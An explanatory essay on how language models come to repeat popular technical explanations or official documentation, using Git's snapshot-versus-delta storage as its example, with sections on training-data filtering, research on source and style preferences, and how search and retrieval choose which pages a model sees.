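# How language models should weigh popular explainers against official documentation and source code

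## Popular explainers, official documentation and source code

A large language model is a program that produces text after training on a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. Many people now ask these models technical questions, such as how a program stores its files, what a setting does or why a command failed. Popular explainers are secondary web pages that tell general readers how a system works, and their writers often aim to rank well in search. Primary technical documentation is what a system's makers publish about it, including the specification, the reference manual, the release notes and, in the broad sense, the source code. The two sometimes contradict each other, and the model's answer then depends on what it learned in training, what a search found and how it weighs the sources.

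### What Git stores

Git, a program software developers use to keep the history of their files, is the subject of a disagreement simple enough to examine in full. Developers save the state of a project by making a commit, a record that contains an author, a date, a message and some information about the files. Writers disagree about what that information is.

Sault College's *Changes, Not Files*, a tutorial for students, says that a commit records how each file changed since the last one. Columbia University's *How does git work?* also tells students that Git keeps only the differences. *Pro Git*, by Scott Chacon and Ben Straub, which Git publishes on its website, contradicts both. It says that older systems such as Subversion store lists of changes, whereas Git records the contents of every file at each commit, and if a file has not changed, Git stores a link to the copy it already has.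 Git's reference manual states that "Git does not store the diff for a commit". A diff is the line-by-line difference between two versions, which Git computes whenever someone asks to see it.

The two colleges are partly right, because Git does sometimes store differences, as a later chapter of the same book, *Packfiles*, shows. There Chacon and Straub commit a source file of 22,044 bytes, add one short line at the end and commit again, and Git stores a second complete object of 22,054 bytes. Then they run Git's clean-up command, which gathers objects into a single "packfile", and the older version shrinks to a 9-byte instruction for rebuilding it from the newer one. (They also write that the newer version takes up 22K of the packfile, which cannot be right, since they give the whole packfile as 7K.) Git also does this automatically when there are too many loose objects or when a user pushes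 to a server.

Both statements are true, but they describe different layers of Git. In Git's object model, a commit points to a complete listing of the project's files. Underneath, the storage format may keep any of those objects as a "delta", a set of instructions for rebuilding it from another object. Git's specification of the pack format describes both layers in adjoining sentences. In a 2006 chat included in Git's documentation, Linus Torvalds, Git's creator, explained that Git confines deltas to packfiles so that the rest of the program can "never deal with deltas at all".

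Git's use of deltas in packfiles supports the tutorials less than it might seem to, because these deltas are not the changes people made between commits. Git picks which objects to pair by type, name and size. It may pair files of the same name from different directories, and it usually rebuilds the older version from the newer one.

Still, some readers need to know about the storage layer. In 2026, engineers at the file-hosting company Dropbox needed to shrink an 87GB repository. Dropbox's *Reducing our monorepo size to improve developer velocity* explains that Git doesn't keep a complete copy of every version of every file. It stores differences between files it judges similar, and by default it judges by the last 16 characters of the file's path. The language code in the paths of Dropbox's translation files comes before those characters, so Git treated files in different languages as similar.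 InfoQ's *Dropbox Collaborates with GitHub to Reduce Monorepo Size from 87GB to 20GB* (2026) reports that the engineers reduced the repository to 20GB by addressing this and related inefficiencies. "Snapshots, not differences" is the right answer for someone asking what comes back when they open last year's version, but it would have been useless to these engineers.

Corrections of the popular claim that git saves only the changes tend to go too far. Packt's *git doesn't use deltas*, a book section, adds in brackets that this is true at least in the case at hand. Kwant's *Do not say "git saves only the changes"*, a note to the makers of a programming course, calls the claim formally incorrect and proposes saying nothing on the subject.

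Git's developers had to decide how much detail to put in their own documentation. In autumn 2025, while drafting a new manual page, the programmer Julia Evans told them that users object that commits "can't be snapshots" because so many copies would fill the disk. One developer, Patrick Steinhardt, suggested adding a few sentences on compression into deltas. Hamano (2025), Git's maintainer, replied on the mailing list that this was not wrong, but that the first explanation should be that even in a huge project each commit changes a handful of files and shares the rest with the previous snapshot. The page that Evans (2025) completed that November uses Hamano's explanation. In its example, a commit changes 2 files out of 1,000, so Git creates two new file objects and reuses 998. This is accurate but leaves out packfiles, so a Dropbox engineer with no other source would still get the wrong idea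 about disk space.

### Who is in a position to know what

"Official" is therefore a poor guide on its own. It helps more to ask what the people behind a text could have known.

Running a program shows what one version does on one machine. Batchelder (2020) checked the snapshot account this way in *Experimenting with git storage*. An experiment can't show whether the developers intend the behaviour or plan to keep it.

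Source code determines what the program does in every case, including those that nobody has tried or described. Git's source code was once also the only full account of how Git encodes a delta. Nguyễn Thái Ngọc Duy, the developer who later described the format in English, noted in Git's change history that the existing "document" was basically one C file. But code rarely includes an explanation of its purpose. Nathaniel Smith, whose questions prompted Torvalds's 2006 explanation, had already read the source and learned little from it.

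A specification defines correct behavior for every compatible program, such as which bytes in a packfile mean "copy this range" and which mean "insert this text". A given program may not comply with it.

Reference manuals describe commands and concepts for users, and their writers can ask developers to review the text. In *A data model for Git (and other docs updates)* (2026), Evans recounts that this review revealed unfamiliar details, such as how Git stores merge conflicts, and led to quite a few changes. About 80 volunteers also read existing manual pages and reported what confused them. Even a good manual is accurate only at the level of detail its writers chose. Evans deliberately left one sentence about sending work to a server vague because the exact rules were too complicated to explain.

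Release notes list what changed in each version, but they don't help with anything that stayed the same. Nesbitt (2026), in *This Week in Source Control*, reports that the notes for a preview of Git 2.98 describe it as the third-to-last release before Git 3.0, which no older tutorial could have included.

Independent analysts examine a system from outside and can work out consequences that its makers never wrote down. *Commits are snapshots, not diffs* (2020), from GitHub, which hosts many Git projects, is one such analysis. Its examples come from Git 2.29.2, so a reader today has to check what has changed since.

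Tutorial writers know where beginners stumble, but their knowledge of the internals depends on what they have read. Zulip's *How Git is different*, a guide for contributors to a chat program, describes Git as storing snapshots and recommends *Pro Git*. *Pro Git* is also written as a tutorial, but it is published on Git's official website, so these categories overlap.

Search-driven explainers are pages written mainly to attract search traffic. Their writers use search engine optimisation (SEO), which means writing and arranging pages so that search engines rank them higher. The writer of such a page may know nothing beyond the text it reworks. *Git Documentation Gets Major Overhaul*, on a site with a sports-betting name, retells Evans's blog post as news. Evans had written that accuracy "turned out to not be that easy", but the article quotes Evans as admitting that it was "harder than I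 thought". The difference matters little here, but the quotation marks make a rewording look like first-hand evidence.

### Simplified, outdated or false

A page can differ from the documentation in ways that don't matter to its readers. The Columbia page begins with the heading "My lies continue" and refers readers who want the details to the Git book. *Do we think of git commits as diffs, snapshots, and/or histories?* (Evans, 2024) goes further and defends the "wrong" picture of commits as diffs. In an informal poll, 51% of respondents thought of a commit mainly as a diff and 42% as a snapshot. Evans knows that commits are snapshots but also mostly thinks of them as diffs, because that picture is consistent, matches what the screen displays and causes few everyday problems.

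Picturing commits as movable diffs causes trouble when users want to undo something. GitHub traces much of the confusion to two commands, one that copies a commit onto another line of work (cherry-pick) and one that replays a series of commits on a new base (rebase). Someone with this picture expects both commands to move the commits. Git instead computes the difference between a commit and its parent, applies it at the new place and writes a new commit. The old commit stays in the repository until a later clean-up, so work that seems lost after a rebase can be recovered until then. A simplification is therefore reliable only for some questions, and few explainers specify which ones.

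The Columbia page goes beyond its scope when it advises against keeping binary files such as images in Git. Its first reason is that diff compares lines, which binary files usually lack. This explanation is false because deltas in a packfile copy ranges of bytes, regardless of line breaks. The advice still holds for the second reason the page gives: a small edit to a compressed image changes most of its contents.

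Sault College's central claim is false as worded, and the accompanying exercise can't support it. In the exercise, a student adds a file to the next commit, edits it again, commits, and sees that the commit doesn't include the second edit. The result would be the same if Git took a snapshot of the file when the student added it, which is how Git works according to the manual.

Outdated statements are a different problem because they were once correct. Chacon and Straub write that Git names everything it stores with SHA-1, a function that turns any content into a 40-character code. Git's list of planned breaking changes includes making another function, SHA-256, the default for new repositories in version 3.0. Chacon (2026) opposes the switch in *Git 3.0's upcoming SHA-256 default will be a costly mistake*. If it goes ahead, the statement in Chacon and Straub's book will no longer describe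 the default.

### Language models as a second case

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026), a Perspective article in *PNAS Nexus*, argues that each common slogan about language models captures one part of the system but exaggerates it into an account of the whole. Some of these slogans began as careful arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of scale, data sources and social harm, but people dropped its qualifications as they repeated it.

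"Just autocomplete" is a fair description of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its penalty is −log p, where p is the probability it gave the token that actually follows, and training adjusts the model's numerical weights to make the average penalty small. Suppose three pages in four continue "Git stores" with "changes" and the fourth with "snapshots". With nothing else to go on, the penalty is lowest when the model gives "changes" a probability of three quarters, whether or not "changes" is correct. The slogan leaves out everything built around the predictor. Lin cites GeneGPT, a language model with access to genetics databases, which scored 0.83 on a benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44.

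The model's probabilities depend on the preceding text, so it can continue a beginner's guide differently from a reference manual. This is why "the average of the internet" is also a wrong description. Bland answers mostly result from companies' choices about settings and further training.

A third slogan, that models simply memorise their training data, is true only of some passages, which they reproduce word for word. Most output recombines patterns from many sources. Lin describes the weights as a lossy, biased compression of the training text. The knowledge a model retains in its weights is called parametric knowledge, and the model has no stored copy of the *Pro Git* chapter to consult.

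After pretraining, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on example instructions with good responses, and on human judgements of which of its answers are better. Both steps change the same weights that carry the model's knowledge, so this later training is not a removable safety filter over a neutral core, as many people picture it. Some products do have separate filters, but with a closed model, outsiders can't tell which behaviour comes from the filter and which from the weights. This is one way the second case is harder than Git, where anyone can read the code.

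Another misconception is that a chatbot remembers everything its users type, or, in the opposite version, that it remembers nothing. The model's weights stay fixed while people use it. Besides its weights, it can draw only on its context, the text it is given when it answers, which includes the conversation so far. A product may also keep documents or user profiles outside the model and copy parts of them into the context. For questions about technical systems, the most important variant is retrieval, in which the product runs a search and places the resulting pages in the context. On FreshQA, a set of factual questions, retrieval improved the accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 32.6% to 49.0%.

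The last pair of claims, that models think like people and that they understand nothing, is the least like the Git dispute, because running a command can't settle it. Lin separates competence at tasks from agency, and credits current models with a good deal of competence but not human-like understanding. Philosophers still argue over that conclusion.

A claim about Git can therefore enter a model's answer in several ways. The model may have learned from both the tutorials and the manual in pretraining, fine-tuning may have made one style of explanation more likely than another, and a search may add the Columbia page, the packfile chapter or both to the context. Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when two documents contradict each other or when a document contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, and a single question about Git can produce both kinds.

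## What a model learns when web pages contradict each other

The version of a disputed claim that a model repeats depends partly on how often each version appeared in its training data and partly on features of the text that have little to do with accuracy.

### What enters the training text

Most pretraining text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), which describes an open dataset, notes that companies releasing a model's weights rarely disclose its training data. The available figures therefore come from datasets that researchers have published.

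In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web crawl of 200 billion tokens by format. They had a large model assign sample pages to one of 24 formats, trained a small classifier on those labels, and ran it on the whole crawl. Documentation, which includes programming references, README files and source code, made up 0.6% of the text. Tutorials made up 3.6%, and listicles ("top 10"-style articles) made up 3.1%.

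That is six times as much tutorial text as documentation, but the ratio for software could be quite different. The tutorial category includes recipes and home repairs, while an explainer about Git might be classified as a personal blog, the largest category at 22.9%. The classifier also matched the large model on only about 92% of the clear cases overall and about 80% in its worst category. Such errors could matter a good deal for a category as small as documentation.

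Models often get source code separately from web pages. *Essential-Web*, for instance, trained one of its test models on equal parts web text and Python code, with the code drawn from a collection of 104.2 million GitHub repositories. So 0.6% understates how much primary material a model may see, if code counts as primary material.

Developers then discard most of the crawl, starting with simple rules. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes this process for FineWeb, an open dataset of 15 trillion tokens. Its developers adopted several rules from an older dataset, C4, including one that drops any page containing a curly bracket. Programs in C, Java and JavaScript are full of curly brackets, and Git uses them to refer to an earlier position of a branch, as in `HEAD@{1}`. The rule removed only 2.8% of tokens in a test, but it is much more likely to remove a manual page with code examples than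 a chatty explanation of the same command. Another rule drops pages on which at least 67% of the lines are shorter than 30 characters, which would remove some plain lists of options.

FineWeb's treatment of duplicates also affects how often a claim appears. The developers removed near-copies within each of 96 snapshots of the web, but not between snapshots, because removing them everywhere made the data worse. In one old snapshot, the 10% that survived was of lower quality than the 90% they had removed. A tutorial that stays online unchanged for ten years can therefore enter the dataset many times. Removing near-copies also won't catch tutorials that make the same claim in different words.

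After the rules are applied, a classifier scores pages for quality. FineWeb-Edu, the stricter selection from FineWeb, sounds as if it should favour school-level pages over manuals. Its developers had Llama 3 (2024) score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a classifier on the scores. They didn't want Llama to reward highly technical pages such as research abstracts, so their prompt told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge. A page gets the fifth point only if it is free of "any non-educational or complex content". The developers kept pages that the classifier scored at least 3, a total of 1.3 trillion tokens. A looser version with a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes another dataset built on FineWeb. Developers still use the strict version, which *EngGPT2* (2026) lists among the training data of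 a recent model.

The filtered text isn't less technical, despite the prompt. The FineWeb developers trained one model on each dataset and compared their perplexity on various kinds of text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p penalty, so a lower value means the model predicted the text better. Perplexity on research papers fell from 32.3 with FineWeb to 23.4 with FineWeb-Edu, and on GitHub code it fell from 5.6 to 5.2. On Wikipedia's computing articles it rose slightly, from 15.6 to 16.1. A likely reason for the overall pattern is that the filter mostly removes material such as product pages and entertainment, and even a dense manual looks educational compared with those. The prompt also allows a third point for a basic tutorial whose concepts are too hard for schoolchildren.

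Wettig and colleagues applied the same classifier and the filter from another open dataset, DCLM, to their own crawl and counted what each kept. The DCLM filter selects text resembling chatbot-style answers and posts from r/ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for very simple explanations. The last column of the table shows a mixture they tuned to raise scores on two benchmarks.

| Format | Cleaned crawl | FineWeb-Edu filter | DCLM filter | Benchmark-tuned mixture |
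|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| Tutorials | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% | 20.3% |
| Listicles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 3.6% | 15.2% | 6.9% | 6.2% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Personal blogs | 22.9% | 16.2% | 26.0% | 19.7% |
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 5.3% |

Both filters, even the one modelled on "explain like I'm five", nearly triple the share of documentation, a larger proportional increase than for tutorials. Tutorials are still three or four times as common as documentation.

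Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model to predict which mixture would do best on two benchmarks. The resulting mixture had almost no documentation and more than five times the original share of tutorials. Most of the increase in tutorials comes from HellaSwag, a benchmark in which models pick the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, a task for which how-to pages are good practice. When they tuned only for the other benchmark, a set of exam questions called MMLU, documentation rose to 1.0%. Neither benchmark measures whether a model can report accurately what a manual says, so a developer who followed the scores could remove most of the manuals without noticing any harm. Wettig and colleagues warn that the predictions are noisy and may not hold for larger models, and nothing in their work shows that companies use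 such a mixture.

Neither filter checks whether a page is correct, though some newer datasets try to. *Essential-Web* labels each page for technical correctness. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) keeps that label and adds another for how quickly a page's information goes out of date, which would be useful for topics such as the coming change of Git's default hash function. But the correctness labels in *Essential-Web* come from a small model that imitates a larger language model. If the larger model learned from its own training data that Git stores only the changes, it may well label a page with the same error as correct.

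### Style and track record

Two pages that contradict each other usually differ in other ways too, and some of those differences affect which one a model learns from. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Formality is Favored* with 1,000 invented people, whom no model could already know about. Each person had two contradictory sets of the same five facts: birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer. One set appeared in five short biographies in one style, such as a newspaper's, and the other in five in another style, such as a social media post's. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a 2023 model, on all the biographies together.

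They then gave the model pairs of short statements, s_A from one version and s_B from the other. Their preference score is the fraction of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to s_A:

Pr(A, B) = (number of pairs with p(s_A) > p(s_B)) / N

where N is the number of pairs, and a score of 50% means no preference. Newspaper style scored 60.7% against social media style and 63.9% against the style of a novel. Good spelling scored 59.5% against bad spelling. Newspapers and scientific reports came out level.

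The scores behind these averages varied a lot. Against social media, newspaper style scored 77.6% for birth dates but only 52.5% for employers. The preference for newspaper style doesn't seem to come from matching the wording of the test, because newspaper style still scored higher when the researchers rewrote the test statements in the style of a novel. The preference grew with model size within one family of models, and it also appeared in two Chinese models tested on Chinese text.

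Nobody has repeated these tests with software documentation, so what follows is extrapolation. Polished explainers and reference manuals both have the style that did well. Among primary sources, the informal ones would be at a disadvantage. For some technical questions, the best sources are informal ones like the 2006 chat in which Torvalds explained where Git keeps its deltas, or Hamano's reply on the mailing list.

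Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to use a text's style as a sign of how often text in that style agrees with the rest of the training data. To test this, they made up two groups of newspapers, A and B, and began biographies with "According to" and a newspaper's name. For some of the invented people, they added neutrally worded biographies that named no source, and most of these agreed with group A. For the other people, the training data contained only one biography from each group, with nothing to settle the disagreement between them.

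The experiment then tested which version the model preferred for the remaining people. When the extra biographies supported both groups equally, the score stayed close to 50%. As the balance shifted towards A, up to nine to one, the model increasingly preferred A's version, even for people about whom A had no outside support. The model could also learn which version to prefer from a subtler cue, whether the volume number of a single invented publication was above or below 1,000.

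The researchers could undo the original preference for newspapers in the same way. It disappeared after training in which newspaper-style and novel-style biographies had equal support, and it reversed when the novel style had nine times as much support. These experiments used fine-tuning, which is short compared with pretraining, so they show that a preference can form this way but not that the original one did.

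If pretraining works similarly, agreement with other pages could help or hurt documentation. A manual agrees with the tutorials about most things, including command names and output, and that should count in its favour. But where the popular account is wrong, the manual is in the minority.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) asked whether a source's record changes how much a model learns from it later, when there is nothing to check it against. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a model on questions and answers about those people. The training data also contained definitions that linked each string to a name, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two meaningless tags. Definitions with one tag always matched the questions and answers,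 while those with the other never did.

In the next stage, the model saw only new definitions, some with each tag. Afterwards, it answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers call the differences small but significant. The differences grew with model size and first became noticeable at about one billion parameters.

When the researchers made the tags less reliable, the gap shrank. But as long as most definitions with the good tag were still true, the false ones influenced the model more than the true definitions with the bad tag.

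For reasons that remain unexplained, a third tag, which the model had never seen before the second stage, did better than the reliable tag when the researchers asked directly whose name a string stood for. It is therefore unclear whether the model had learned to trust the reliable tag or only to discount the unreliable one. When the researchers trained on the data from both stages at once, the reliable tag did better than the third.

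Documentation often has something like a tag, such as the "NAME" and "SYNOPSIS" headings at the start of every Git manual page. A model could learn that text under such headings helps predict other text, like the command output that people paste into forums. Many other pages lose the most obvious sign of their origin, their web address, unless developers add it to the extracted text that the model sees.

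### Errors that follow a rule

When a correct and an incorrect version of a claim look alike and appear equally often, a model might still favour the correct one if errors are harder to learn than truths. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct derivation and once with a wrong one in the same format. The errors were random in one set of training texts and coherent in another, meaning that a single false rule produced all the wrong answers for each type of problem.

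Researchers usually measure a model's preference by comparing the probabilities it gives to the correct answer and to one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this method can indicate a preference the model doesn't have. Suppose half the answers in the training data are correct and the other half are split evenly among ten wrong answers. A model that merely reproduces these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. The correct answer then wins every comparison, even though the wrong answers together are just as probable.

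Krestnikov's own measure adds up all the wrong answers that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + P(false₁) + P(false₂) + …)

For the model in the example, the share is 50% no matter how many forms the error takes. A share above 50% shows a real preference for the correct answer.

In models with 86 million parameters, the correct answer's share against random errors was 59.0%. With a second set of training texts, from a different generator, it was 59.4%. The older measures make this result look much stronger. On the same models, the correct answer had a 77.6% share against the one wrong answer that had appeared in training, and it won 87.4% of paired comparisons.

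Smaller models showed no preference in the main experiment, with shares between 18.6% and 44.1%. These shares are low partly because of a flaw in the measure, since very small models assign a lot of probability to wrong answers that never appeared in their training data. With the second set of texts, the preference appeared at 12 million parameters.

The models showed no preference for true answers over coherent errors at any size. They favoured the true answer 43.5% to 48.8% of the time. This was below 50% largely because the false answers happened to be slightly shorter, and shorter strings get more probability. With lengths equal, the range was 46.7% to 49.3%. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by consistently replacing each name with another, so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". The models didn't favour the true paragraphs there either.

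When errors were coherent, models preferred the more frequent answer. They preferred the false answer in 72% of pairs when the false rule produced 60% of the training examples, and in 90% when it produced 80%. With four random errors for every correct derivation, the correct answer got 36.1%, more than its 20% share of the derivations.

In a further experiment, Krestnikov tested what makes an error hard to filter out. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and only the way the training text picked one varied. When the wrong answer was chosen at random, the correct answer's share was between 54.5% and 56.8% in models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When a digit in the problem determined the choice, a pattern a model can learn, the share dropped to between 43.1% and 44.7%. When the choice depended on two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was just under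 50%.

This doesn't mean that the models adopted the false system. In the 474-million-parameter models, the correct answer still had a 65.1% share against the particular wrong answer that fit the pattern. The models may have shifted probability from the correct answer to all the others. Krestnikov's saved results can't distinguish these possibilities. The two sets of training texts also contained different problems.

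Krestnikov has withdrawn some claims from an earlier version of the paper. The main one was that training is a form of compression, so a model should reject a false system more strongly the more information it takes to describe. Two experiments seemed to confirm this, but the effect disappeared when the correct answer was compared with all the wrong answers. Going from one false rule to two raised the proportion of pairs that the correct answer won from 47% to 79%, but its share against all the wrong answers hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Making a single false rule more complicated, by having it store up to 64 constants, raised the share from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one wrong answer in the training text, but the share against all of them fell to 51.3%. Krestnikov also drops the claims that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance and that the preference exists in models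 of every size. The title still mentions compression, but the paper now treats it as "motivation, not a measured mechanism".

### How well the comparison fits popular explanations

"Git stores only the changes" resembles a coherent error, because many pages repeat the same claim and it leads to consistent answers to other questions. Someone who believes it will say that a commit is about as big as the edit, that opening an old version means replaying edits, and that moving a commit means moving its edits. Mistakes about a command's options are more likely to differ from one page to the next. If Krestnikov's results carry over, training would eliminate some of these scattered mistakes even where they outnumber correct statements, but whether a model learned the popular explanation would depend mostly on how often it appears.

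It may not be so simple. The mathematics texts contained little besides the competing derivations to show which rule was right. The web contains much other evidence about Git, such as records of people running commands, and some of it fits only one account. For example, the packfile demonstration in *Pro Git*, where a one-line edit creates a second complete object, could not happen if Git stored only changes. Krestnikov reports that training text with chained verification helped the correct answer against coherent errors, but measured this only with the paired comparisons.

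Popular explanations also tend to be partly right. The correct answer did beat one of Krestnikov's false rules, the simplest in the experiment with stored constants, with a share of 55.6% at 86 million parameters and 62.6% at 3.5 million. That rule had one wrong multiplication in an otherwise correct derivation. A good tutorial with one false sentence about storage is arguably closer to this than to a rule that is wrong throughout. Krestnikov has no explanation for the exception, so it's hard to tell which kind of rule a given explainer resembles.

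The mathematics texts also gave the model no way to tell the two kinds of derivation apart in advance. The experiments on style and tags suggest that web pages contain many cues to which kind of page they are. A model can continue a beginner's guide differently from a manual, so it can learn both accounts of Git, and a casual question from a beginner may well prompt the account in the beginner's guide.

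The largest of these models had about three billion parameters, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models. Larger models might draw better conclusions from scattered evidence, but judging by the learnable-pattern experiment, they would also be better at learning false patterns.

### Misconceptions in finished models

TruthfulQA, a test from 2022, is the classic evidence that models repeat falsehoods common among people. Krestnikov cites this finding and describes the coherent-error experiments as a controlled form of it. TruthfulQA is less useful for testing what today's models have absorbed from the web. Its questions have been public for years, so a model may answer them correctly because its training data included discussions of the test.

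Researchers still use the TruthfulQA questions for other purposes. In *ConflictScore* (2026), the model gets a question with two possible answers and a set of web documents, and has to choose the more reliable answer where the documents conflict. If its response contains conflicting information, the researchers prompt it again, pointing out the conflict and telling it to put accuracy ahead of agreeing with the majority of sources. This tests how a model handles documents it is given, not what it learned in training. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that repetition in such documents can also sway the answer.

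*Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) covers a subject closer to technical documentation. Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues gave five models, including GPT-5-Mini and Llama 3.1, quiz questions, vulnerable code and whole projects. They collected the answers that scored 60% or less and grouped the recurring errors into a list of 51 misconceptions about software security.

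Some of these errors sound like ones a person might pick up from a simplified web page. Models recommended HTTPS, which encrypts the connection to a website, as a defence against cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets the site to deliver malicious code. They treated MD5, a function that computes a fingerprint of a file, as a kind of encryption. They also treated a popular type of database library as enough to prevent SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. Siddiq and colleagues found that many of the errors resemble ones other researchers had recorded among students, such as the belief that encryption solves everything.

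Other errors don't look like popular beliefs. For instance, models invented an attack called "Distributed XSS", which reads like a blend of "cross-site scripting" (XSS) and "distributed denial-of-service". Siddiq and colleagues conclude that the models aren't simply copying human misunderstandings.

The list doesn't show where any of the errors came from. A model could have learned the HTTPS mistake from hundreds of explainers, or produced it on its own because pages about web security tend to mention HTTPS and cross-site scripting together. To find out, someone would have to search the training data for the claim and count how often it appears, and the makers of most models don't let outsiders do that.

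## Which pages a model finds when it searches

A model that learned the popular account of Git in training can still answer correctly if a search puts a better page in its context. But the search involves several steps, and most of them can favour an explainer over a manual.

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, treats the chance that an answer cites a particular page as a product of three probabilities:

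Pr(cited) = Pr(search) × Pr(retrieved | search) × Pr(cited | retrieved)

In one study that Martinez reviews, ChatGPT answered without searching the web 57.8% of the time. If a search found the Git manual half the time, and the model cited it in half of those cases, the manual would appear in only about one answer in ten (0.422 × 0.5 × 0.5).

### From the question to a handful of passages

A product that searches needs a query, and people describe problems in their own words. Someone who wonders why a repository takes up so much space is unlikely to type "packfiles", the title of the *Pro Git* chapter that explains it. An explainer can use the title "Why is my Git repository so big?"

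A model that knows the manual's terms could rephrase the question in them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature in which one copy of the company's model, Claude, plans an investigation and other copies search the web in parallel. These agents (models that use tools over many steps) tended to write long, specific queries that returned few results, so the developers instructed them to start with short, broad ones. That is sensible for exploring a subject, but a short query such as "git storage" is also likely to return general explainers.

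Commercial search engines keep most details of their ranking secret, but researchers' test systems show how the parts fit together. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) uses one that cuts each page into overlapping passages of 512 tokens and scores each passage against the query. Shared words count for 30% of the score, and closeness in meaning, measured with lists of numbers called embeddings, counts for 70%. A second model, the reranker, then reads up to 50 of the highest-scoring passages alongside the query and keeps 12. The model that writes the answer receives only those 12, or about 6,000 tokens at most.

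A heading that repeats the question should help a passage in all of these comparisons. Splitting pages into passages causes more problems for manuals, whose writers often define a term once and rely on it for several screens. A passage from the middle may state that "the object" holds the complete contents without mentioning commits, or even Git. ReadMe lists several patterns that reduce a page's citations, including references to later sections, sections that don't restate their subject, and introductions that make the answer hard to find. The company sells documentation software and a tool for finding these patterns. Splitting a page can also separate a statement from its qualification. *Pro Git* covers snapshots and packfiles in separate chapters, so the 12 passages could easily cover only snapshots.

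A manual usually has one web address, whereas any number of sites can repeat the same explanation. *AI Citation Sources 2026* (Pandurangi, 2026) reports a test by Stacker, which distributes articles to news sites, and its partner Scrunch. AI products cited eight articles in 7.6% of cases when the articles were on the brand's own website and in 34% when news sites carried them. Stacker profits from this conclusion, but one would expect some increase just because there were more copies to find.

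### Opening the page

Some products then fetch whole pages. For *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) set up a small documentation website and asked nine coding agents and six chatbots to get the documentation from its address. Nine of the 15 tools made a single request. Four made two requests, one of which was only a preliminary check. Cline made four, looking for machine-readable descriptions of the interface. Only Junie fetched several pages one after another.

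This behaviour favours an explainer that covers its subject on one page over a manual that spreads it across twenty. The prompt only asked the agents to fetch pages, though, and they might follow more links when they have a question to answer.

Some documentation sites send an almost empty page and rely on JavaScript, code that runs in the reader's browser, to fill in the text. Of the nine coding agents, only Aider and OpenCode used a full browser that runs this code. The other seven agents' software suggests they would have trouble with such pages, but the test didn't measure this because Borysenko's site didn't need JavaScript. None of the 15 tools requested llms.txt, a file in which some sites list their documentation for language models.

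### Content farms in a research tool

Even when a search finds good sources, an agent may not open them. Anthropic reports that early versions of its research feature consistently chose content farms (sites that mass-produce pages to attract search traffic) over authoritative sources that ranked lower, such as academic PDFs and personal blogs.

Human testers noticed this. The developers also had a language model grade the answers, partly on whether they used primary sources rather than weaker secondary ones. Anthropic nonetheless presents the content farms as an example of what human testers catch and automated tests miss. The developers added rules of thumb about source quality to the agents' instructions, which helped resolve the problem. Anthropic gives no figures, so it's hard to tell how much of the problem remained.

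The finding is about research questions in general, and the models are from 2025. It applies to software documentation only where manuals also rank below the pages that explain them. Instructions of this kind can't make an agent prefer a manual that its search didn't return. A rule that favoured official-looking websites would also have excluded the personal blogs that Anthropic counts among the better sources.

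### Google's three lists

In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 11,500 queries in December 2025 to compare the sources returned by ordinary Google search, the AI Overviews that appear above its results, and Google's chatbot model Gemini 2.5 Flash. AI Overviews appeared for 51.5% of a representative sample of real queries, but for 94.6% of questions from the "explain like I'm five" forum, where people ask how things work.

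Jaccard similarity measures the overlap between two lists as the number of pages on both divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 0.18 for search and AI Overviews, 0.16 for search and Gemini, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini. With about nine pages on each list, 0.18 means search and the AI Overview share fewer than three pages on average.

| | Google Search | AI Overviews | Gemini |
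|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between two runs of the same query | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Sources from the 1,000 most popular websites | 37.8% | 36.5% | 27.9% |
| Top source from those websites | 52.7% | 40.0% | 32.6% |

Random variation between runs is too small to explain the low overlap. Google Search and Bing also overlap little with each other. On a measure that gives more weight to the top results, they scored 0.14 in a smaller sample, while Google Search scored 0.23 against AI Overviews and 0.21 against Gemini.

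Both AI products were less likely than search to use popular websites, government sites and university sites, and more likely to use Google's own sites, such as YouTube. Official documentation was not one of the categories. Many manuals are on little-visited websites, but many content farms also get few visits, so the shift away from popular sites could lead the products to use more of either.

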